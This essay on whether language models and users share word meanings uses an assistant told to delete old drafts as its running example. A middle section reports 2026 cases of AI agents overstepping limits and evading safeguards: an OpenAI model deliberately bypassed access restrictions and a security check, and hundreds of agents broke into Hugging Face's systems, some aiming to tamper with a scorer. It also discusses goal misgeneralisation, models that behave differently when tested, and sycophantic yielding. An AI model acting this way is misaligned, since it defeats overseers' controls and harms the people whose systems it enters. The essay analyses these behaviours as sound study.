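| Models belong to chains of communication (Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes | Yes | The history of the words |
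| Only chatbots refer | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Exchanges with people |
| Søgaard's own view | Yes | Yes | Both internal structure and history |

Søgaard groups the octopus argument with the view that models have only syntax, though he suspects that people who hold this view would accept inferential semantics if pressed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not accept it, arguing that even "and" is meaningless in a model's output because an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as the rules for "and" without expressing anything.

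Søgaard thinks history can't fully account for meaning. Suppose two models learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one by relying on the word "slams" and the other by relying on the name "Benny". Their training text has the same history, but the model that relies on "slams" seems to understand the sentence better. In favour of internal structure, he cites research in which people extracted bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples, by matching the structures that models had learned from different languages. This is strong evidence that the structures are alike, but it can't rule out a proxy function, which would preserve the structure too.

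Søgaard also rejects the view that only chatbots refer. If a model were already so good at conversation that training on feedback left it unchanged, the model before training and the chatbot after it would be identical. Yet on this view, only the chatbot's words would refer to anything. Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist may not, since Twin Earth involves people who are alike in every relevant inner respect but refer to different things. The difference wouldn't matter to the user, because both systems would delete the same files.

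### Shared causes, with and without tools

The condition of shared causes requires both parties' words to be connected to the same objects and events. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared the difficulty for a system that only handles symbols to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. Externalists have a partial answer. People who knew about the things being defined wrote the definitions, so the words refer to those things even if a reader can't tell which they are. Similarly, "draft" could refer to drafts in the output of a model that has learned only from text.

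But a model can't learn what is in the user's folder this morning from the history of the word "draft". Her instruction is about particular files, which the training text probably never mentions. A model without tools has only her description of them, so if she wrongly says that a file has a newer version, the model can't check. Inherited word use can therefore stand in for perception for a word's general meaning, but not when the task depends on the state of particular things.

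Tools can fill this gap. When the assistant lists the folder, it receives more text, but the files on the disk cause this text, so adding a file changes the listing. The same lines in a computer manual would have no connection with her files. Images can add details that nobody has described, such as "final" handwritten on a scanned page. The assistant can also move a file and list the folder again to check whether the right one has gone. Likewise, an octopus with a camera on the island could see the bear and the sticks, whatever we decided about the meaning of its messages.

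Access to the world doesn't by itself show that a system means anything. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could perceive its surroundings, make plans and carry them out. Nunes and Antunes point out that human programmers had worked out how its symbols related to the world, so the meaning came from the programmers. This is a fair reason to doubt that Shakey meant anything by its symbols. But if someone told it to push a block and it pushed that block, the instruction and the action still concerned the same object.

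Having tools doesn't guarantee shared causes. The assistant may rely on an hour-old listing after the user has moved a file. She may be looking at a copy of the folder on her laptop that hasn't synced with the server. A model can also write a plausible listing without running the command, and the files in it may not exist.

### What following an instruction requires

To follow an instruction, an assistant has to track what the user means, but it doesn't have to mean anything itself. A sheepdog that circles left when the shepherd whistles has done what he asked without saying anything. The assistant does have to send commands to the computer, but a delete command removes a file whether or not the sender meant anything by it.

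Tracking a user's meaning takes more than getting the right result. Suppose a program has a button labelled "Delete old drafts" that removes every file nobody has touched for a year. A user who means reading B gets what she wants, but the button would do the same if she meant A. An assistant tracks her meaning better if it would keep the only copy in folder 21 after she mentioned that she couldn't bear to lose any text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models interpret questions as people do, but an assistant could respond to such evidence even if they are right.

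The meaning of the assistant's own words seems to matter more when the assistant talks to the user. Suppose it asks, "Shall I delete the drafts that have a newer version?" and she answers, "Yes." If the question was meaningless, it isn't obvious what she has agreed to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that she agreed to the question as she understood it. This works as long as the assistant then deletes the drafts that have a newer version and no others. Ersatz meaning is enough here, provided that the assistant's actions reliably fit what a competent English speaker would take its words to mean.

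The same goes for its report that it deleted three drafts. If such reports are reliable, she can use them much as a driver uses a fuel gauge. But they wouldn't be testimony, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye note, and if one were false, she couldn't accuse the assistant of lying.

Mutual expectation is harder to achieve without attitudes, because an expectation is an attitude. An interpretationist can credit the assistant with expectations about the user if those expectations explain its behaviour well, for example if it queries a request that departs from her usual practice. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, only the user has any expectations. She and the assistant could still agree in practice about which deletions carry out her instruction, but they wouldn't have a convention in Lewis's sense.

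## Do people and models sort things alike and extend words alike?

We can observe how a model groups things and how it applies a word to a new case, whatever we decide about the model's own words. These observations bear on two of the five conditions of agreement, same sorting and same continuation. People don't meet either condition perfectly, so a fair test compares how much a model and a user differ with how much two users differ.

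### How far people differ over common nouns

In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato counts as a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much of this ordinary meaning people share. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each participant was given one of the ten as a target, such as a finch, and saw every pair of the other nine, such as a whale and a penguin. They chose which of the two was more similar to the target. Every pair came up twice, and participants repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

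They agreed much less with each other. Marti and colleagues report average agreement of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across the words, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The figure is hard to interpret. With two options, people answering by coin toss would also agree half the time. The average over all pairs in a large group can't fall much below half, whatever people answer, so 33% can't be a plain rate of agreement.

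Their other, clearer analysis used a statistical model to group people whose answers fitted a single pattern. The model allowed for people answering inconsistently and favored fewer groups. With 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician.

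To estimate how many further groups exist in the whole population, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If n people fall into S groups, of which f₁ have one member and f₂ have two, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂).

When many groups have only one member, a larger sample would probably turn up more groups. For example, if 100 people fall into 8 groups, 4 with one member and 2 with two members, the estimated total is 8 + 0.99 × 4²/(2 × 2), or about 12 groups. Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

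In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. The number of groups was about the same as in the first experiment.

Participants in the first experiment also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer they did. They typically guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. This poses a difficulty for the condition of mutual expectation, because people expect more agreement than there is.

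These people may still mean the same thing by "finch". Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds, which is all they need to carry out "Count the finches". A birdwatcher knows more about finches than her neighbours do, yet they can all talk about the finch on the fence. *Avoiding Conflict* links such differences in word knowledge to differences in expertise, and defends the view that speakers can coordinate even when their concepts differ.

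Speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India, showed the opposite combination, in that they mostly recognised the same things but often called them by different words. *Naming in a multilingual context* reports how they named 663 pictures of objects. On average, about 91% of responses identified the right thing, but only 71% used the most common name for it. Some pictures had as many as seven correct names.

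Agreement is weakest at the edges of a category. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who found that people disagreed more about which objects were cups and which were bowls when the objects were unusual. So it would be unreasonable to require a model to agree with its user about every borderline case. It should differ from her no more than another competent speaker would, and should agree with her in cases that all such speakers find obvious.

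### Comparing a model with people

In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues compared models with people on a similar task. They gave language models sets of three objects from a list of 1,854 and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers, they worked out 66 dimensions on which the models' judgements depended. These dimensions grouped the objects into familiar categories, much as people's judgements do. This is good evidence that models and people sort common objects in broadly the same way, though it doesn't show that they agree about unusual ones.

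These studies usually compare a model's answers with the pooled answers of many people. Psychologists have warned since the 1960s that a pooled average may not resemble any individual participant. Suppose 60 of 100 users would sort drafts by interpretation A and 40 by interpretation B. An assistant that always uses A could do very well in a comparison with the pooled answers but would be wrong about 40 of the users.

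### Must concepts come before values?

*Concept Alignment* argues that an AI system must share our concepts before we can hope to align its values with ours. People state values in words, so a system may accept the wording of a value and still apply it to the wrong cases. In one of its examples, a young child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about who should get which glass.

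*Concept Alignment* also cites a classifier from about ten years ago that learned to call snow "wolf". Its makers chose training photographs that would produce this fault, to see whether people would notice it. The case shows that a system can sort its training examples as we do and then sort new ones differently, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

*Concept Alignment* argues that good performance in language is not enough and proposes that people and machines share a conceptual structure. This requirement seems too strong, given how much people's own concepts vary. The paper accepts that two people may think of different apples when they hear "apple" and still understand each other well enough. It sets a higher standard of proof for machines because they lack the bodies and experiences that people have in common. That is reasonable, since we know less about where a machine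 will go wrong. But the paper's examples all involve systems that treat particular cases differently from us, and we can test for this without first showing that the underlying concepts match.

What people care about affects which files they call old, so an assistant may need to learn their concepts and values together rather than learning the concepts first.

### Writing out a rule and applying it

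Mathematics makes it easier to test whether people and models extend a rule the same way, because nobody disputes the right answer to a new case. Barman and colleagues tested whether ten models could state a general rule and then apply it. They took 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and paired each with a new problem that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers.

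In one pair of problems, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Her income is (a − b − c) × d, which is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18. In the second problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing, uses 53 for calibration and sells the rest for $17 each. The same formula gives (347 − 89 − 53) × 17, or $3,485.

Barman and colleagues gave each model three tasks: solve the second problem directly, write a formula for the first problem after being told which letter stood for which quantity, and apply that formula to the second problem. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, a smaller and a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 90.2% and 91.6% of the problems directly. When they used their own formulas, the larger model still got 86.9% right but the smaller one got only 72.0%, a gap that a test of direct answers alone would have missed.

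The scores fell much further when the numbers grew to thirteen digits. Qwen3-32B got 43.5% right with its own formulas, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 59.3% to 2.3%. Qwen3-32B had written correct formulas for 191 of the 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to the ordinary numbers but only 90 to the very large ones.

Most of this second fall seems to come from the arithmetic. In a control test, Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the large numbers already matched to their letters, but no formula. It scored 45.3%, about the same as with its own formula. The problems were hard because the numbers were too large for it to calculate with reliably, not because it had to use the formula.

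They also tested whether models could keep applying one simple rule. The prompt explained how to add two numbers column by column: add the last digits and any carry, write the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, remove the digits just used, and repeat. The models had to write out every step and then give the sum. On 100 sums of each length, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with 5-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%.

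A calculation helps show whether this looks like an accumulation of slips. If slips were independent and equally likely in every column, a model's accuracy on 35-digit sums would be its accuracy on 5-digit sums raised to the seventh power, because a 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns.

| Model | 5 digits, observed | 35 digits, if slips stay equally likely | 35 digits, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
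| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 0.90⁷ ≈ 48% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 0.82⁷ ≈ 25% | 0% |

Qwen3-32B does only a little worse than expected from a constant error rate. Llama-3.1-70B does much worse, so something other than the number of columns must be hurting its performance.

Barman and colleagues found a sharper break in smaller models that they trained on sums of limited length. One model, SmolLM-135M, was trained on numbers of up to six digits and got 95% of such sums right. With one or two more digits it got 16% right, and with three or four more it got none. If the model were only making slips at a steady rate per column, so few extra columns would hardly lower its score. Its answers mostly match ours up to the length it was trained on but not just beyond it, which is a clear failure of same continuation.

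Where the break occurs also depends on the model's design. Another small model, trained on numbers of up to twenty digits, at first got every longer sum wrong. When Barman and colleagues changed how it represents digit positions but kept the same range of training sums, it got 73% right with one or two extra digits and 34% with three or four.

### Right answers and the stated rule

A correct sum doesn't show that a model followed the rule in the prompt. Barman and colleagues say in their main text that only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. They report in their appendix that even lenient marking found no correct records. The two statements conflict, but under either one, most of the correct sums came with an incorrect record of the steps.

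In one example, the model adds 55,900 and 40,560. It removes the digits correctly at each step but keeps writing zeros in the answer column, so its final step would give 100,000. It then states the correct answer, 96,460. It must have reached that answer in some other way, which a reader can't identify from the sum alone.

They found the same problem when they gave models a rule from geometry, such as how to check whether three points lie on a line, and asked for a yes or no with working. OLMo-2-32B, an open model, answered 57% of the questions correctly but gave sound working for only 18%. The correct answer was yes for half the questions and no for the other half, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

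Whether this matters depends on the instruction. If a user only wants the right drafts deleted, she may not care how the assistant finds them. But if she told it to open each file and check for a newer version before deleting anything, an assistant that guesses correctly from the file names hasn't done what she asked, and she couldn't tell that from twenty folders of correct results.

Wrong sums don't show that a model means something other than addition, any more than they do for the man who forgets to carry. We treat people's errors as slips partly because they would accept the correct answer if someone took them through the sum again. Barman and colleagues didn't test whether the models would accept such correction. They point out that other people hold a speaker to a rule by correcting them, whereas a benchmark is a fixed record of past judgements.

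The tests also provide little evidence about the best systems of 2026. Barman and colleagues included no frontier models, turned off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, and gave no model a calculator. They limit their conclusions to the conditions they tested.

Even so, slips on long tasks matter to users. Barman and colleagues give the example "all emails from John before July 15 require action", which a model can check only by applying one rule to each message in a list. In a simpler version of this task, they asked Llama-3.1-70B whether every number in a sequence was positive. Explaining a checking procedure to the model improved its accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. An assistant with this weakness might understand exactly what a user means by "old drafts" and still delete the wrong files from a folder of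 ten thousand.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can perform worse at its task because it lacks an ability, such as adding long numbers. It can also act competently in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, because it learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2022, with a video game called CoinRun. The player has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained system still ran and jumped skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had required the same behaviour in every training level, just as readings A and B require the same deletions in the first twenty folders.

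Like the robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards, the CoinRun system had no instructions in words to misunderstand. With an assistant that does take instructions, goal misgeneralisation could show up in two ways. The assistant might have learned to take "old" as B because A and B always applied to the same things in its training, in which case it misreads a user who means A. Or it might have learned to finish tasks no matter what, because training never required it to stop short. It could then understand that a user has forbidden something and do it anyway.

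Both cases end with a missing file and seem to call for training on more varied examples, but the examples would have to differ. An assistant that misreads "old" needs examples of folders where the two readings pick out different files. If the assistant ignores prohibitions, it needs tasks that it can't finish without breaking one, and feedback that favours leaving those tasks unfinished.

### Agents that went outside their instructions in 2026

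Reports on AI agents in 2026 provide more evidence than a missing file does, because the agents wrote out some of their reasoning as they worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The challenge's instructions were to submit results to a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way past restrictions meant to block outside access, then followed the challenge's instructions.

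The model had two conflicting instructions. Most people would take "only to Slack" to override a general rule written for everyone who enters the challenge, and the blocked access was also a strong sign that OpenAI didn't want the model to post elsewhere. The model might have misread the challenge's rules as taking priority. OpenAI doesn't report what the model wrote about the conflict, so we can't be sure why it chose as it did, but it is hard to believe that it thought the public submission was permitted.

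OpenAI's second case is clearer. A security check blocked the model when it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then bypassed the check and wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so on purpose, so it can't have misunderstood what the check was for.

A model may also fail to follow an instruction because it has forgotten it, rather than because it misread it or chose to disobey. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember made the long-running model behave better. In such cases, the user and the model may have agreed at the start about what she wanted, but the agreement didn't last for the whole task. A user who gives an instruction on Monday and checks on Friday can't tell from the files alone which of these happened.

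The largest case came in July 2026, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents had written. The agents were taking a computer security test in which each had to exploit one specified weakness in a practice program. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

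The instructions had clearly restricted the agents to the specified weakness. METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended, and found no case of an agent concluding that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Although the agent broke this restriction, it and its developers shared the restriction's meaning, because they counted the same actions as permitted and the same actions as forbidden.

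Some of the agents may have been mistaken about who could instruct them. They sent each other requests and assignments, and METR says they may have taken these as instructions. One of the researchers involved noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If they extended this lesson to a situation their developers never had in mind, that would be a failure of same continuation, but about whose instructions the agents should follow, not about the meaning of "authorised". That mistake wouldn't excuse the agents that had said the attack was outside their task.

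Goal misgeneralisation is also a plausible explanation. METR had AI systems classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. For 97 of them, the reasons included learning about or gaining access to the program that would score their work. This suggests that they were pursuing a passing score, which in training may usually have gone together with doing the task properly. But METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation remains a guess. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

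METR ran its classifiers on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts to assess whether agents knew they were outside their task. It relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the material, and found that they made mistakes. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what led it to act. These weaknesses don't make a misreading likely, since several agents correctly stated the limits of their task in their own words. The more serious doubt is how many of the 700 would have said the same.

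### When a system knows that it is being tested

The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were taking a test. They had read a paper about it and believed a scorer would check the record of their actions to see whether they had used the specified weakness. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed clear interest in tampering with the record. In the cases METR saw, they always said they wanted to get past the automated scorer, never to deceive people.

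This makes agreement in tests harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks her assistant is nine times as likely to follow reading A everywhere as to follow A in tests and B in ordinary use. She then runs an obvious test with folders that A and B treat differently, and the assistant follows A on all of them. This result was certain under both hypotheses, so the odds are still nine to one. Testing two thousand more folders wouldn't change the odds, as long as the assistant could tell that they were part of a test.

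The two hypotheses resemble addition and quus, except that they diverge where the testing stops rather than at the number 57. It is determinate which of them is true. If the developer gave the assistant a test folder that the assistant mistook for ordinary work, the result would be evidence for one hypothesis and against the other. But it is difficult to make a test that the assistant can't recognise.

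An assistant may behave differently in tests and in ordinary use without understanding words differently, though. A learner may stop completely at every stop sign during her driving test and roll past them a month later. She understood the signs equally well both times but became less willing to obey them. Likewise, an assistant that kept the only copy in folder 21 during a test but deleted the only copy in a user's real folder might have understood the instruction both times. If so, the test reliably indicated how the assistant would interpret the instruction, but not whether it would follow it.

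Tests can also mislead when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because real tasks are longer and messier. OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures of its long-running model, which came to light only when staff began using it. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in actual use. It still expects that tests will never perfectly match the conditions of actual use, so it combines them with limited release and close monitoring.

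## Do conversation and correction bring people and models to a shared understanding?

No test covers every file a user will have, so she and the assistant have to discover some of their differences as they work. She can ask which drafts it is about to delete, and it can ask what she means by "old". Whether these exchanges succeed bears on two of the conditions of agreement, mutual expectation and mutual correction.

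### Enough understanding for the purpose

People in conversation build up common ground, which is what they take each other to know and accept. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that saying something isn't enough to add it to the common ground. In a conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their view, Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed she had understood it.

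A contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. Moves that advance it, such as clarifying questions, acknowledgements and repairs, are called grounding acts.

People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just for signs of trouble. This evidence may be an "uh huh", a fitting next step such as an answer to the question, or continued attention. This seems to start a regress, because the speaker would then have to show that he had understood the "uh huh", and so on. Clark and Brennan reply that a fitting next step ends the series, since it shows understanding and moves the conversation on at the same time.

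The parties stop clarifying when both believe that the hearer has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This requires far less than full knowledge of the speaker's intentions. A user who wants an assistant to delete her old drafts doesn't have to convey her view of every possible file. The two only have to rule out the misunderstandings that would make this task go wrong. A rough understanding is enough for listing the drafts, but deleting them requires a better one.

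Such evidence can still fit both reading A and reading B. For example, the assistant might name three files before deleting them, and those files might be the right ones under both readings. To reveal the difference, the user or the assistant has to raise a case like the one in folder 21, perhaps by asking whether "old" includes a draft with no newer version.

### How often models ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) compared the grounding acts of people with those of OpenAI's models of the time. In emotional support conversations, the models mostly used fewer grounding acts than people did and seldom used them in the same places. Most agreement scores were below 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One OpenAI model trained with an older method asked follow-up questions about as often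 as people, and the gap was larger in newer models. Shaikh and colleagues suspected that the example answers and preference ratings used in later training had caused the gap.

Since then, the rate at which models ask for clarification has risen and fallen. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) gave three later models instructions from a puzzle game, many of which fitted more than one piece. When the models saw pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 also targeted its questions fairly well, asking on 22.3% of the turns where the model in the original game had placed the wrong piece and on 11.1% of those where it placed the right one.

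To see whether the models could tell when they were unsure, Poelitz and colleagues had them estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one. They measured the spread of these estimates by entropy, which is ln *n* when a model gives *n* pieces equal probability. As they made the instructions vaguer, entropy rose from 1.29, slightly less than that of an even split among 4 pieces (ln 4 ≈ 1.39), to 2.77, the entropy of an even split among 16. Errors rose from 0% to 77%. So the models' estimates reflected the vagueness, even though they seldom asked about it.

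Adding pieces that resembled the right one raised errors from 19% to 50%, but barely raised entropy. Often the model shifted its probability to one of the look-alikes and was almost as confident as before. This is the more worrying result for the drafts, because "old" isn't an obviously vague instruction. An assistant that has settled on reading B may give A so little probability that it doesn't ask which one the user meant.

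### Working with and without a shared view

The game comes from an earlier experiment in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which paired 40 people with GPT-4.1. One partner, the Helper, saw a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had 24 pieces and had to build the pattern from the Helper's messages. Each pair solved four puzzles that reused the same pieces. In half the pairs, the Helper received snapshots of the Worker's board, and in the other half the Helper had only words.

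Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly with the shared view, but they didn't improve from one puzzle to the next with or without it. Human partners usually talk more when they can't see each other's work. These pairs didn't, and they used fewer clarifications and repairs without the shared view. When one person asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see her progress, then gave the next instruction instead of asking her to describe the board.

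Part of the difficulty may lie with the people. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI system. By contrast, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing a video game together and found that they readily asked for clarification and repaired misunderstandings. Those pairs spoke aloud in a virtual world, so their results can't be compared directly with the puzzle experiment's. The puzzle experiment also had no human pairs, and it tested only one model, which is no longer among the strongest.

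Its design also leaves open how much of the difference is due to common ground. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that a proper test must keep the information constant and vary only whether the parties share it. Hiding the board makes the information unshared, but it also takes that information away from the Helper. The result does show, more simply, that people need to see what the model has done.

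In their later experiment, Poelitz and colleagues tested whether better messages could make up for the missing view. They showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each move. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
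| The description, with doubt expressed about some of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed where the model's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped even though the model hadn't detected its mistake, because people could compare the description with what the Helper had asked for. Similarly, a user can catch a misreading if the assistant reports it is about to delete "the only copy of the March draft" rather than "an old draft".

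Expressions of doubt helped further only when the experimenters, who knew the answers, chose where to put them. When their placement followed the model's own estimates, people did worse than with the description alone. In this experiment, those estimates distinguished correct moves from incorrect ones no better than chance. People were judging someone else's game, and only 36% of the moves were correct, so the percentages may not hold for everyday use.

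### Clarifying questions and false reassurance

Developers have begun to build assistants that ask questions before they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects users by giving 180 people three everyday decisions each. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, one that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

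In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether she would rather install it herself, and she says yes. It then recommends a lock that she can install herself but that takes two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions felt better understood than those who hadn't. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46%. They accepted more of the sound recommendations (76%, compared with 61%), which may be a real benefit, since these also matched the preferences they had just given. But they also accepted more of the faulty ones (52%, compared with 39%).

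Most of this second rise came from recommendations with a fault close to what the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of these, as in the case of the lock, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. The question about installation added the user's preference to the common ground. It gave her no evidence that the assistant had kept track of her deadline, but people seem to have treated questions like this one as such evidence.

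Zheng and colleagues built the recommendations from paragraphs that language models had written in advance, and they didn't separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of getting an answer that suited the person's preferences. The drop in how often people reported the faults, from 38% to 30%, could also be due to chance. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to judge clarifying questions by how well understood people feel. If the assistant asks whether to include subfolders and the user says yes, she may check its list of old drafts less carefully, even though they haven't settled what "old" means.

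### Do models and people settle on shorter names?

People who refer to the same thing repeatedly tend to shorten their description of it. Someone describing an abstract shape might begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and soon say "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement between partners a conceptual pact. It is an example of mutual expectation, because the short name works only if each partner can expect the other to remember what it stands for.

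*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports earlier work in which models understood the shortened names a partner used almost as well as people did, but had trouble shortening the names they used themselves.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, examined whether the names models use depend on their partner. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one player describes a shape and the other picks it from a board of 20 pieces, and compared them with 42 human pairs. Both groups nearly always succeeded, but the totals average about 129 words a round for the GPT-5 pairs and about 21 for the human pairs.

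They then matched some rounds with rounds from a different pair describing the same shape at about the same stage of the game. People's wording overlapped more with their own partner's than with a stranger's, and this difference grew during the game. The GPT-5 agents' wording overlapped almost completely in both cases, evidently because they had the same training and the same task. The comparison comes close to the standard set by *Unconfounding Common Ground*, because speakers from different pairs both know the shape and lack only a shared history.

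A user isn't a copy of the model, so she can't rely on this kind of agreement. In the puzzle game, which paired people with a model, partners used fewer names in common over time. GPT-4.1 kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while people used shorter descriptions. People adapted more than the model did. They adopted the identification numbers it introduced, and one person typed "put ID0 on 0,0".

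Training can help models form shared names. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for both success and brevity when naming shapes. Over a game, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. Rewarding brevity alone produced short messages that worked less well. In the work on post-training, models also got better at forming shared names after training on ordinary human conversations, without practising the game.

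Models can therefore become less wordy, and their wordiness doesn't show that they fail to understand. People shorten names to save effort, but saving effort matters less to a model. A short name can also hide a disagreement. If the user and the assistant come to call the weekly job "the usual clean-up", the name saves time, but it is even less clear than "delete the old drafts" about what to do with a draft that has no other copy.

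### Assent and repair

An assistant's agreement is poor evidence of understanding if it would have agreed whatever the user said. It can reply "Right, only the superseded drafts", repeating her words, and still sort by B. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to match the user's views at the expense of truth or balance. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, explain why training on approval encourages it. A user who dislikes an answer often gives her highest rating to a reply that gives way, so the training favours giving way.

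They tested this with conversations in which a user makes a debatable claim and then insists on it without offering new evidence. In their example, a user wants to put her whole emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns her that the fund should be stable, but endorses the plan after she replies that she has done her research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Annotators attributed only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's to new evidence or argument.

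Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a model reveals more about its understanding when it resolves a disagreement by giving reasons than when it simply agrees. Following Wittgenstein, they point out that two parties may both use the word "fairness" and apply it differently. If the model explains why it is changing its position, the user can see how it applies the word, whereas repeating the user's view hides any difference. Similarly, with the word "old", the user learns more from "I kept this file because its text exists nowhere else" than from "Understood", and she can check the explanation in folder 22.

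But training also shapes the reasons a model gives. If raters prefer answers that include reasons, a model can learn to supply them even when they played no part in what it did. Barman and colleagues found models giving correct sums after incorrect working, so a model's explanation can differ from what it actually does. A stated reason is better evidence than assent only if the assistant's later actions fit it, and Vishwarupe and colleagues scored only replies.

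Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask who should decide which reasons count as principled, since people from different traditions may disagree. Their own figures depend on such judgements. Annotators had to count doubtful cases as giving way, which would tend to raise the figure for giving way, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. They wrote the conversations themselves and present the results only as an illustration.

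Instructions raise a further difficulty, because a user has an authority over what she meant that she doesn't have over facts about cryptocurrency. If she says "I meant the superseded ones", the assistant should accept this without asking for an argument. But if she insists that a file has a newer version and the folder contains none, the assistant should tell her before deleting anything. Mutual correction requires both responses, so a general measure of how well the assistant resists pressure won't show whether it meets the condition.

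### What a correction changes

Suppose the user says "No, keep that" at folder 21, and the assistant apologises and leaves the file alone. How long the correction lasts depends on where it is stored.

| Where the correction goes | What it changes | Whom it affects | Why it may not last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current context | The text the model works from in this conversation | This user, for now | The conversation ends, or software shortens or drops the earlier text |
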